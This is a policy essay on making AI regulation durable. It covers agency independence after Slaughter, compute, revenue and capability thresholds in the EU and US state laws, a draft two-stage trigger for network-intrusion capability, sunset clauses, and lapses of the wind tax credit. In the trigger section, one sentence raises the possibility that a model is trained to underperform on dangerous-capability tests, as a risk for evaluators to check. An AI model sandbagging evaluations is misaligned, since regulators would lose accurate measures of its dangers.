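The Federal Reserve is the main exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld protection for the Fed's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency could hardly claim a tradition like the Fed's, which goes back to the first national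 banks.

The Court did not define the limits of executive power, so a body that only tests models and publishes the results might still have members protected from removal at will. It also did not rule on "inferior officers", who work under a department head. The decision rests on the powers of the US president, so it doesn't stop a state from protecting its own officials. California's constitution, for instance, lets the legislature remove a utilities commissioner only by a two-thirds vote and for stated faults. A state could give an AI regulator the same protection, but Congress could still override the rules the regulator enforced.

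Congress has other ways to slow a president. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, procedures an agency must follow before it acts, a minimum number of members present (a quorum) and supermajority votes. A supermajority requirement can partly replace removal protection if the law counts it against all seats, including empty ones. For example, a five-member commission might need four votes to change a published standard. If a president fired the two opposition members, only three votes would remain and the standard would stay. The president could nominate friendlier replacements, but the Senate would have to confirm them.

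The same requirement would stop the commission from updating a standard that new models had made useless. It could also let one side paralyse the commission by leaving seats vacant. The Federal Election Commission needs four members to act and lacked them for most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020. Congress should therefore require a supermajority only for changes to published standards, and let a simple majority investigate companies and impose fines.

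Firing a commissioner also doesn't repeal the commission's rules. To change a rule, the new members still have to consult the public and justify the change in court. After *Slaughter*, this procedure protects companies better than commissioners' job security does.

A legislature should also be careful about how much power it delegates, since it may be unable to take that power back. Justice Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his control over regulation, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to enact it. If Congress creates a strong AI agency under a president it trusts, the next president will inherit the agency with all its powers.

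### Objections to independent agencies

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. This risk is high with frontier AI because the agency would oversee only five to ten companies and would hire from them. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found in 2003 that American states with elected utility regulators had lower electricity prices than states where politicians appointed them. This fits the view that appointed regulators favor companies more, though low prices may also leave too little money for investment. An AI law can reduce the risk by requiring a waiting period before people move between the agency and developers, disclosing meetings between them, and paying enough to attract experts from elsewhere.

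Critics also say that nobody votes for an independent regulator. The majority in *Slaughter* added that officials who escape the president's control often become more obedient to Congress, which controls their budget and can summon them to hearings. Majone defends independence for technical questions with broadly shared goals, but not for decisions about who should gain and who should lose. Setting the test for whether a model can help design a pathogen is mostly technical, but deciding how much economic growth to give up for safety is not. A legislature that leaves that decision to an agency can expect politicians to fight over the agency's appointments.

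Slow rulemaking also causes problems. If an AI agency took the four years that the Government Accountability Office found to be average, its rule would apply to models several generations newer than those it had studied. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines would prevent this if met, but an office with no staff or budget would struggle to meet them. A better solution is to put lasting duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities, in rules and let the agency update the list of accepted tests on a fixed timetable.

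Some independent agencies have been very unpredictable. The Federal Communications Commission adopted "net neutrality" rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, in 2015, repealed them in 2017, and restored them in 2024. Each vote was 3–2 along party lines. A court struck the rules down in January 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission's reversals over crypto were similar. In both cases, a change of president gave the other party a majority, and a bare majority was enough to reverse the policy. Independence from daily instructions gives companies little predictability if one election can change the agency's majority.

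### The EU AI Office

The European Union chose to supervise frontier AI from within its executive, the European Commission, rather than create an independent agency. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission set up the office by its own decision in January 2024 and could reorganise it the same way. By contrast, EU law requires each national data protection regulator to act with "complete independence".

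The Office is less exposed to politics than the table suggests, because the Commission has some independence. Commissioners serve five-year terms and may not take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. The AI Act can change only if the Commission proposes an amendment and both the Parliament and a large majority of member states agree. A European developer can therefore be more confident than an American one that its duties will remain law.

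A developer can be less sure how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes Europe's own AI industry, so it may have reasons unrelated to safety to be lenient or harsh with a developer. The AI Act provides a partial check: a scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. If the Commission had to publish its reply to each alert, developers could see whether it was following the experts' advice or other interests. The Commission could also give the Office's director a fixed term and promise to publish any instruction it gives about a particular company. Neither step would need a new agency.

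## Writing triggers into the statute

Developers have to guess what a regulator will decide, even if it has every safeguard against political pressure. A legislature can make some of those decisions in advance with a statutory trigger, a condition written into law that automatically starts, tightens or ends a duty. For example, a law could require a developer to hire an outside auditor once its yearly revenue passes a certain amount, whoever is in power at the time.

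A developer can do little to predict a vote in Congress, but it can plan how much computing power its next model will use and test early versions for dangerous abilities. A statutory trigger therefore replaces political uncertainty with uncertainty the developer can reduce itself. It also eases time inconsistency, because legislators choose the consequence before they know which company will face it and before that company has sunk money into the model. Developers get these benefits only if they know what activates the trigger, so a classified threshold, such as the one in the June 2026 order on AI models, is of little use to them.

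A trigger needs four parts:

1. A condition that people can measure.
2. Someone to measure it, preferably not only the company that would bear the consequence.
3. A consequence that follows without a further decision.
4. A way to correct errors, since any measure will sometimes catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

SB 53 contains good criteria for a trigger condition. According to the text in AGORA, when California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions each year, it must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, how simple it is to determine whether they are covered, and whether outsiders could verify that.

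### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Condition | Who measures it | What starts automatically | How to correct a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations | Developer, which notifies the Commission | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks | Developer can contest it, and the Commission can add models or change the threshold |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Incident reports, and a safety framework for large developers | Legislature amends the law |
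| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Developer, which files a statement with the state | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Legislature amends the law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Developer, which files a statement with the state | Similar duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Legislature amends the law |

The EU has the lowest threshold and the most ways to correct it. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). Developers can give early notice because they allocate computing power before training begins (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*).

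A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It must change the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and the European Parliament or the member states then have three months to object. The EU has postponed some of the Act's other duties but has not changed this threshold.

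The three American states set the threshold ten times higher than the EU does, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's rules but not California's. All three states count the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California and New York also cover a developer as soon as it starts a training run meant to exceed the threshold, so it can learn its duties before the final total is known.

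The $500 million test counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies. Accountants can check it, and a developer knows roughly where it stands by January. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and use it only internally. It would have to report incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or hire the auditor Illinois requires until its revenue met the test.

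Under all four laws, the duties start automatically but the penalties do not. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. The same is true in California. New York bars large developers from operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but the fine for failing to file one is only $1,000 a day.

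A trigger can also replace a state duty with a federal one. If California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal incident-reporting rule as at least as strict as the state's, a developer can follow the federal rule instead. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. Illinois extends this approach to its whole law, but only for federal rules that also require independent audits. Developers can therefore see in advance what kind of federal law would relieve them of state duties, even if Congress says nothing about pre-emption.

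### When a deadline starts

The starting point of an incident-report deadline can matter as much as its length. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from "a determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident.

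Suppose engineers find convincing but incomplete evidence on March 1 and confirm it on March 10. In Illinois the report is due by March 4. In New York it is also due by March 4, or by March 13 if a court lets the developer wait for its own determination. In California it is due by March 16 or March 25, depending on what counts as discovery. Legislators in New York and California could remove the doubt by adopting Illinois's wording.

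The definition of an incident creates a more serious delay. In all three states, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Even if thieves copied a developer's most dangerous model, that clause would not require a report until somebody was hurt. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a broader definition that includes loss of property. If the theft itself counted as an incident, the reporting deadline would start while there was still time to warn possible targets.

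Illinois's audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and need an auditor from April 1. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the delay gives developers time to combine their Illinois preparations with those for California and New York.

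A date is the simplest trigger because nobody has to measure anything and no company can avoid it, but legislators have to guess when everyone will be ready. An early draft of SB 53 postponed audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law dropped the audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's legislators also removed audits from the RAISE Act.

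### How a computing threshold goes out of date

Anderljung and Korinek describe computing power as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for its risk. They cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable AI systems grew 4.2 times a year. At that rate, a threshold that a legislature sets at the level of today's largest model would be a tenth of the largest model's computing power after about 19 months, and about a seventieth after three years. The law would then cover many models that are no longer at the frontier, and a small regulator would have less time for the ones that are.

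The same threshold can miss dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a system may run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each below the threshold. Some training effort has also shifted away from the first, largest run, which was expected to take about 99% of the total when governments first proposed computing thresholds. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later training took 10–20%.

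This makes the total harder to define. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and another model uses 2 × 10^25 to write practice problems for the new one. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the practice problems and 1.1 × 10^26 with them. The state definitions don't mention synthetic data, so the developer can't be sure whether it has passed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that failed runs raise the same question, and that states with identical thresholds may answer it differently.

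A regulator can settle such questions in guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law. Under the EU's guidelines, for instance, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Changing the threshold itself is more sensitive, because whoever can update it can also surprise developers. In 2024 a California Assembly committee proposed letting an agency revise SB 1047's definition of a covered model from 2027. SB 53 leaves that decision to the legislature, which is more predictable but keeps up with technology less well. A legislature could get some of both benefits by writing a formula into the law. For example, the regulator could be required to calculate the threshold every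 January as a tenth of the largest training run reported the year before. Older models would fall below the threshold as it rose, so the law should continue to cover any model that has already shown a dangerous ability.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by basing the trigger on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike California's revenue test, it would cover a start-up that spends that much but has no sales.

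They give three main reasons. First, the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update the condition less often. Second, some dangers, such as a spy on the staff or a stolen algorithm, come from the company rather than any one model. Third, if a company must report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using, nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a "new" model.

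They compare AI with finance, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. American law regulates banks largely as companies, but it approves medicines one by one, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI model is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

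A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. A second objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. Their reply to this is weaker. They accept that their approach would then be insufficient, but think the leading developers would still need special rules.

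The state laws are a hybrid: they use both computing power and revenue as conditions, and their duties cover security and internal management as well as models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. But neither computing power nor company size can show that a particular model has become dangerous. A law meant to tighten when that happens also needs a trigger based on what the model can do.

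### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Capability thresholds already have some legal force in California, although the legislature didn't write them. SB 53 requires large developers to adopt a framework that defines their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes how they respond, and a developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer can change the framework and has up to 30 days to publish the change with a justification, so it could move a threshold that its model was about to cross and explain afterward. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would make the commitment firmer.

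Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators should use dangerous capabilities to decide whom a law covers. Researchers disagree about how to measure many of these capabilities, which may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A company would also have a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought it under regulation. This last objection is much weaker if the law already covers the company and requires the tests regardless of their results, so that the capabilities found determine only how strict its duties become.

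### What American banks' capital triggers achieved

American banking law has used escalating triggers of this kind since 1991. During the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded with Prompt Corrective Action, which requires regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs its losses.

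| Category | Main measure | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulator must also take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
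| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulator must normally put the bank in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

Risky loans count in full toward risk-weighted assets, while safe government bonds count for little or nothing. A bank must meet several other ratio requirements, and failing any one can lower its category.

The 90-day rule leaves the regulator some discretion. The regulator can choose another course if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. The decision lapses unless the regulator renews it every 90 days. After about nine months, a bank still in the lowest category must go into receivership unless, among other conditions, the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that it is viable.

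The triggers seem to have changed banks' behaviour before any regulator had to act. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks near or below the minimum raised their capital ratios after the rules took effect, without taking on more credit risk to compensate.

The financial crisis was a harder test: more than 400 banks failed between 2008 and 2011, and the deposit insurance fund was $20.9 billion in deficit at the end of 2009. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the triggers had not prevented widespread losses to the fund, partly because capital tends to fall after other signs of trouble appear. It found that measures such as loan quality and liquidity helped predict failure, and recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. The inspectors general of three agencies reported the same year that regulators had closed critically undercapitalised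 banks promptly, but that losses were still large.

Capital lags because a bank's accounts can take months to show a loss. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and its loans to builders have lost 10 in value. Until it records the loss, its accounts still show capital of 8, although its true capital is −2. When it does record the loss, it may fall straight from a safe category to insolvency, before the milder measures can take effect. The problem continued after the crisis. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, because its capital ratios left out most of the losses on its bonds.

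Officials can also avoid a trigger by adjusting the measurement. In May 2008 a federal regulator let IndyMac, a California savings bank, count $18 million it had just received as part of its capital at the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category on paper, so it didn't need a waiver to take brokered deposits. The bank failed that July and cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

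Computing power can be measured early but is a weak indicator of how dangerous an AI model is, and waiting for an incident to prove the danger means acting late. Capability tests fall between the two, but they lack standards like the accounting rules that make banks' figures comparable.

Companies also try to stay on the safe side of thresholds, and whether that serves the law's purpose depends on what is measured. A bank does so by holding more capital, which is what Congress wanted, but a developer may stay under a computing threshold by training a slightly smaller model that is just as dangerous. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that French firms cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin. Phasing in duties over several thresholds gives companies less reason to stay just below any one of them, because crossing it costs less.

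### A two-stage trigger for hacking ability

The following draft applies to large frontier developers and to one ability, breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Testing.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must let a licensed evaluator test it on 50 isolated networks. The evaluator chooses the tools and time limit, tests a version without safeguards, and receives the same fee whatever the result.
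2. **Stage one.** If the model breaks into 10 or more networks, the developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours, protect the model's weights to a published security standard before release, and have the model tested again every three months.
3. **Stage two.** If the model breaks into 25 or more, a second evaluator must test it within 30 days on 50 networks of its own design, and general release waits for the result. If the second score is also 25 or more, the developer may offer the model only to approved users until an evaluator finds that, with safeguards on, it breaks into fewer than 10.
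4. **Correction.** If the second score is below 25, the limit on release ends that day. If it is below 10, the stage-one duties end too. The developer receives the full test records and can ask the regulator to cancel a result because of a technical error.
5. **Changes and waivers.** The regulator may change the test method once a year with six months' notice, but keeps the networks secret so that nobody can train a model on them. It can waive a consequence only in a published decision that gives reasons and expires after 30 days.

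A model that breaks into 24 networks would just miss stage two, so the developer could release it, but the stage-one duties would apply. Those duties reduce but don't remove the advantage of stopping at 24. The developer might still train the model to perform badly in tests, so the evaluator should look for signs that the model is underperforming.

Luck matters a great deal this close to the threshold. If the model's true success rate is 48% and the results on different networks are independent, it has about a 44% chance of reaching 25 on a fresh set. Requiring two such scores cuts the chance of a stage-two restriction to about 20% per round, but over five rounds in a year the chance rises to about two-thirds. A developer with a borderline model should plan for stage two even if the model passes at first.

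The second test mainly guards against false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 40% has about a 10% chance of reaching 25 successes once, but only a 1% chance of doing so twice. However, requiring both results means the regulator misses dangerous models slightly more often. A single test would catch a model with a true success rate of 60% about 94% of the time, while two tests would catch it 89% of the time.

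Now suppose the first evaluator accidentally leaves an administrator's password where the model can find it, and the model breaks into 30 networks. Repeating the test on the same networks would repeat the mistake, so the second evaluator has to build its own. If the model breaks into only six of those, both stages end at once. The developer has lost up to 30 days of sales, which could be expensive in a close race. The regulator could shorten the delay by booking a second evaluator before each major release, so the repeat test can begin the day after a high score.

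## Setting sunset clauses, review dates and postponements

Triggers based on computing power or test results depend on what a developer does, but laws also set dates on which duties start, end or come up for review. Legislatures often move these dates. They also often fail to agree, so how far a developer can rely on a date depends mainly on what happens if the legislature does nothing.

### If the legislature does nothing

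| Device | Example | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it | US tax credit for wind power | The law ends |
| Mandatory review, which requires a report by a set date | California's yearly review of its frontier model definitions | The law continues unchanged |
| Delayed start date, which gives firms time to prepare | Illinois's audits, from 2028 | The duty starts on that date |
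| Late postponement, which moves a start date shortly before it arrives | The EU's 2026 delay of its high-risk AI duties | The original date stands |
| Exemption for existing projects | High-risk AI systems already on sale in the EU | The exemption continues |

When many veto players can block legislation, a permanent law is hard to repeal and an expiring law is just as hard to renew. If Congress has a 20% chance of passing any bill about audits this year, a permanent audit duty has at least an 80% chance of surviving the year, while a duty that expires this year has at most a 20% chance of being renewed.

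The EU compromises by setting end dates for some of the Commission's powers under the AI Act but renewing them by default. These include the power to change the computing threshold for general-purpose models. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, that power lasts five years from August 1, 2024, then renews for another five unless the European Parliament or the member states object at least three months before it ends. The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before the end, so legislators have six months to study the evidence before the deadline for objecting.

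### Does an expiry date bring a fresh look?

The case for sunset clauses is strongest when technology changes quickly. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments acting early may lock in poorly designed rules, while AI capabilities advance within months. They recommend definitions that a regulator can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A sunset clause addresses the same problem more crudely, by letting a useless rule lapse without a majority vote to repeal it. It can also win over cautious legislators, who may accept a five-year experiment but not a permanent duty. Temporary pre-emption of state laws has the same appeal.

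The American tax credit for wind power gives little support to the theory that an expiry date also makes legislators examine whether a law works. Congress renewed the credit five times between 1999 and 2006, yet Wiser, Bolinger and Barbose (2007), in *Using the Federal Production Tax Credit to Build a Durable Market*, found that few people had tried to evaluate its effects. Congress changed some details, such as which energy sources qualified, but Barradale suggests in *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* that the short renewals may have had more to do with how Congress calculates its budget. A legislature that wants evidence should pay for an evaluation and have it delivered well before the renewal vote.

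The main argument against expiry is that it makes the law uncertain around the expiry date. Firms may delay investing until the vote, and they may find lobbying a better use of their money than compliance. The wind credit is a good test of how much harm this does, because Congress let it lapse several times.

### What happened when the wind credit lapsed

The credit, which Congress created in 1992, pays a wind farm for each unit of electricity it generates in its first ten years. For most of the credit's history, a farm had to start operating before the expiry date to qualify. By 1999, when the credit first expired, it had supported more than 500 megawatts of new capacity.

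| Year | Status of the credit | New capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Renewed in December 1999 after lapsing for six months | 43 |
| 2001 | In force, expiring in December | About 1,700 |
| 2002 | Renewed in March after lapsing for two months | 410 |
| 2003 | In force, expiring in December | About 1,700 |
| 2004 | Renewed in October after lapsing for nine months | 480 |
| 2006 | In force, with renewal before expiry | Over 2,400 |
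| 2012 | In force, expiring in December | 13,131 |
| 2013 | Renewed on January 2 | 1,087 |

The capacity figures up to 2004 come from EC&M's *Blowing It*. The 2006 figure and the early renewal dates come from Wiser and colleagues. The last two figures come from an industry association quoted in TriplePundit's *U.S. Wind Energy Could Double, But It's Deja-vu All Over Again* (2014).

Congress made each of these renewals retroactive, so the lapses left no gap in the credit. Construction still fell sharply, and the length of the lapse made little difference. New capacity fell by 76% in 2002, when the credit lapsed for about two months, and by 92% in 2013, when it lapsed for about two days. By the time Congress voted in January 2013, suppliers had already slowed down. Wind projects generally take 12 to 18 months to develop (Brown, 2012, *U.S. Renewable Electricity*), so a last-minute renewal comes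 too late to restore construction the following year.

Each rush caused part of the slump that followed. Developers opened 59 wind farms in December 2012, which made up about 40% of that year's new capacity, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Wind industry installs almost 5,300 MW of capacity in December* (2013). Brown reported forecasts that 2013 would bring only 2,000 to 4,000 megawatts even if Congress extended the credit, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 if it did not. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand were also holding wind back. Comparing a boom year with the slump that followed therefore exaggerates the effect of the lapse. Much of the investment also came back, and by the end of 2013 a record 12,000 megawatts were under construction.

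The smooth growth from 2005 to 2009, when the credit never lapsed, is evidence that stable policy helps investment. But more states were also requiring utilities to buy renewable power in those years, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012).

### Why doubt can be worse than losing the credit

Barradale argues that doubt about renewal did more damage than losing the credit would have. Suppose wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents. With the credit, a developer can sell to a utility for 3 cents. If the credit is gone for good, the developer can sell for 5 cents, as long as the utility values the power that highly. When renewal is uncertain, lenders assume the credit won't return, so the developer needs 5 cents. But the utility won't pay more than 3 cents, because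 the developer would keep the extra 2 cents if Congress renewed the credit. The two sides then don't sign a contract, even if the utility values the power at 6 cents.

A contract with two prices, one for each outcome, would solve the problem. Barradale found that utilities avoided such contracts, partly because they did not want Congress to learn that they would buy wind power without the credit.

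In her 2006 survey of people who had attended wind energy conferences, respondents estimated on average that permanently ending the credit would reduce the number of projects going ahead by 67%. This is somewhat less than the actual falls of 72% to 92% in 2002, 2004 and 2013. The comparison supports her argument only weakly, because the actual falls started from boom years and fewer than one in ten of the people she contacted answered.

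Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, estimates that wind developers in 2011 saw only a 30% chance of renewal. Many rushed to build with the turbines then available, although turbines were getting better and cheaper. If developers had been sure of renewal, they would have started 53% fewer projects that year and 24% more per year from 2012 to 2018. The total number of wind farms would have been about the same, but they would have produced 8.7% more electricity because of newer turbines. Chen puts the gain to society at $5.9 billion.

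Telling developers earlier whether Congress would renew the credit, without making renewal more likely, would have achieved only 14% of that gain. The rest came from raising the odds of renewal, so a longer commitment helps far more than an early vote.

These estimates assume that developers expected a lapsed credit never to return. But Wiser and colleagues thought that developers in the earlier lapses probably expected the credit to return and waited for it. They also estimated that the boom-and-bust cycle may have added up to 12% to the cost of building wind farms.

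Long commitments can fail too. Congress promised a much longer subsidy window in 2022, then cut it short in 2025 under a new president.

Temporary tax provisions are common enough that early drafts of the paper behind the EPU index included a measure of them. Baker and colleagues added up the present value of tax provisions scheduled to expire, so larger and earlier expirations counted for more. They left this component out of the published index so they could extend the index to other countries and earlier decades, but continued to report it separately. A regulator could build a similar measure for AI safety duties with expiry dates, using only the text of the laws. But it would count a provision Congress always renews and one it intends to end as equally uncertain.

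### Why an expiring safety duty is different

Developers rush to meet the deadline for an expiring credit because they lose money if they miss it. An expiring duty instead encourages firms to delay, since they may never have to comply. If a law requires yearly audits until the end of 2032, a developer has little reason to open a new test facility in 2031.

The politics would probably be different as well. Wind companies lobbied hard for their credit whenever it was about to expire. The cost of a safety duty falls on a few rich developers, while its benefits are spread across the public. Auditors would lobby for renewal, but they might be much smaller than the companies they audit. A sunset clause is therefore more likely to end a safety duty than the wind credit's long run of renewals suggests.

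A government could use the rush by offering a temporary subsidy for test facilities. It would probably get the facilities sooner, but with equipment designed for today's models, much as the wind credit paid for older turbines.

### Late postponements in the EU and Colorado

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" if it is used for purposes such as hiring, education or policing, or as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Duties for the first group were due to start on August 2, 2026. They depended on technical standards that were not ready and national authorities that some countries had not set up. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package.

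While the negotiations continued, firms had to prepare for two possible deadlines. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that if the talks ran past August, regulators could enforce duties that the final law might then excuse. The proposal would also have let the Commission start the duties early if it decided that standards and other compliance tools were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates.

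Colorado postponed its 2024 AI Act once and then replaced it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), the governor signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in the regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they agreed only on a later start date. A federal court paused enforcement in April 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) recounts that the replacement followed a lawsuit by xAI and came weeks before the new start date, so the original law never took effect.

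| Change | Final text | Old start date | Days between them | New start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's first delay | August 28, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | 157 | June 30, 2026 |
| Colorado's replacement law | May 14, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 47 | January 1, 2027 |
| EU delay, stand-alone systems | July 24, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | 9 | December 2, 2027 |
| EU delay, AI in regulated products | July 24, 2026 | August 2, 2027 | 374 | August 2, 2028 |

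For the EU's stand-alone systems, firms had 256 days' notice of the postponement counting from the Commission's proposal, 87 from the political agreement on May 7 and nine from publication. A cautious firm would have kept preparing at least until May, because the original deadline would still have applied if the talks had failed.

Firms that had prepared for the EU deadline can still use most of their work. At a discount rate of 10%, spending 100 on compliance sixteen months early costs about 12, plus the cost of running the system in the meantime. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) advises companies to keep preparing.

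But firms that waited may have gained an exemption as well as extra time. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date until their design changes significantly. Moving the date by sixteen months therefore extends the exemption to every stand-alone system launched in those months. A company that sells even one unit before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties. A rival that paid to comply by August 2026 does not get that money back. Frequent updates may end many of these exemptions early, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

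In Colorado, some of the preparation lost its legal purpose. The new law drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) tells firms that had prepared for the original law that they were "preparing for the wrong thing". A company's list of the AI systems it uses is still helpful, because the company has to tell people when such a system influences an important decision about them.

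Neither change postponed a frontier safety duty, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original schedule. But in both places, companies that had put off preparing benefited from the delay, and frontier developers may remember that as Illinois's audits approach.

A legislature that may need to postpone a duty should decide whether to do so before firms have to start preparing. If preparation takes a year, a decision about an August 2026 deadline should come by August 2025. When the likely cause of delay is a missing standard, the law can start the duty twelve months after the regulator publishes the standard, with a fixed latest date so that a slow regulator can't postpone it forever. If the standard is still missing on that date, a safe harbour could protect firms that publish and follow a reasonable method of their own.

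### Choosing a term for an audit law

A legislature can choose how long a duty should last by comparing how long firms need to recover their investment, how quickly AI changes, and when legislators will be able to vote.

Suppose Congress passes an audit law that takes effect on January 1, 2028. A developer can build a test facility for 100. Construction takes a year, and the facility then saves 40 a year in audit costs for as long as the law requires audits. Ignoring interest, the facility pays for itself three and a half years after construction starts. The last column of the table assumes that the computing power of the largest training run keeps growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, the estimate that Anderljung and Korinek cite.

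| Term | Duty ends | Last time to start building without relying on renewal | Growth in the largest training run over the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | End of 2030 | Mid-2027, before the law takes effect | 74 times |
| 5 years | End of 2032 | Mid-2029 | About 1,300 times |
| 8 years | End of 2035 | Mid-2032 | About 97,000 times |

Growth may slow long before 2035, but even three years is far too long to keep the same list of tests, and it is too short to justify the facility. No single term suits both, which is another reason to combine a long-lasting duty with a list of tests that the regulator updates every year.

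A five-year term still has a problem, because developers would stop building after eighteen months unless they expected renewal. Congress can avoid this by holding each renewal decision early and making renewal the default:

1. **January 2028:** The duty starts, with an end date of December 31, 2032. The regulator updates the list of tests each January and gives six months' notice.
2. **January 2029:** A new Congress and president take office after the November 2028 elections.
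3. **March 2029:** An independent evaluator reports on what the audits found and what they cost.
4. **June 30, 2029:** If Congress has not passed a law to keep the 2032 end date, the duty continues until the end of 2034.
5. **June 30, 2031, and every two years after that:** Congress faces the same choice, and the end date moves back by two years unless it acts.

Until Congress decides to let the duty end, a developer always has at least three and a half years left, enough to recover the cost of a facility. The June deadlines also give newly elected members six months to study the issue. By contrast, the wind credit's expiry dates after 1999 all fell on December 31, which in 2012 was only weeks after an election.

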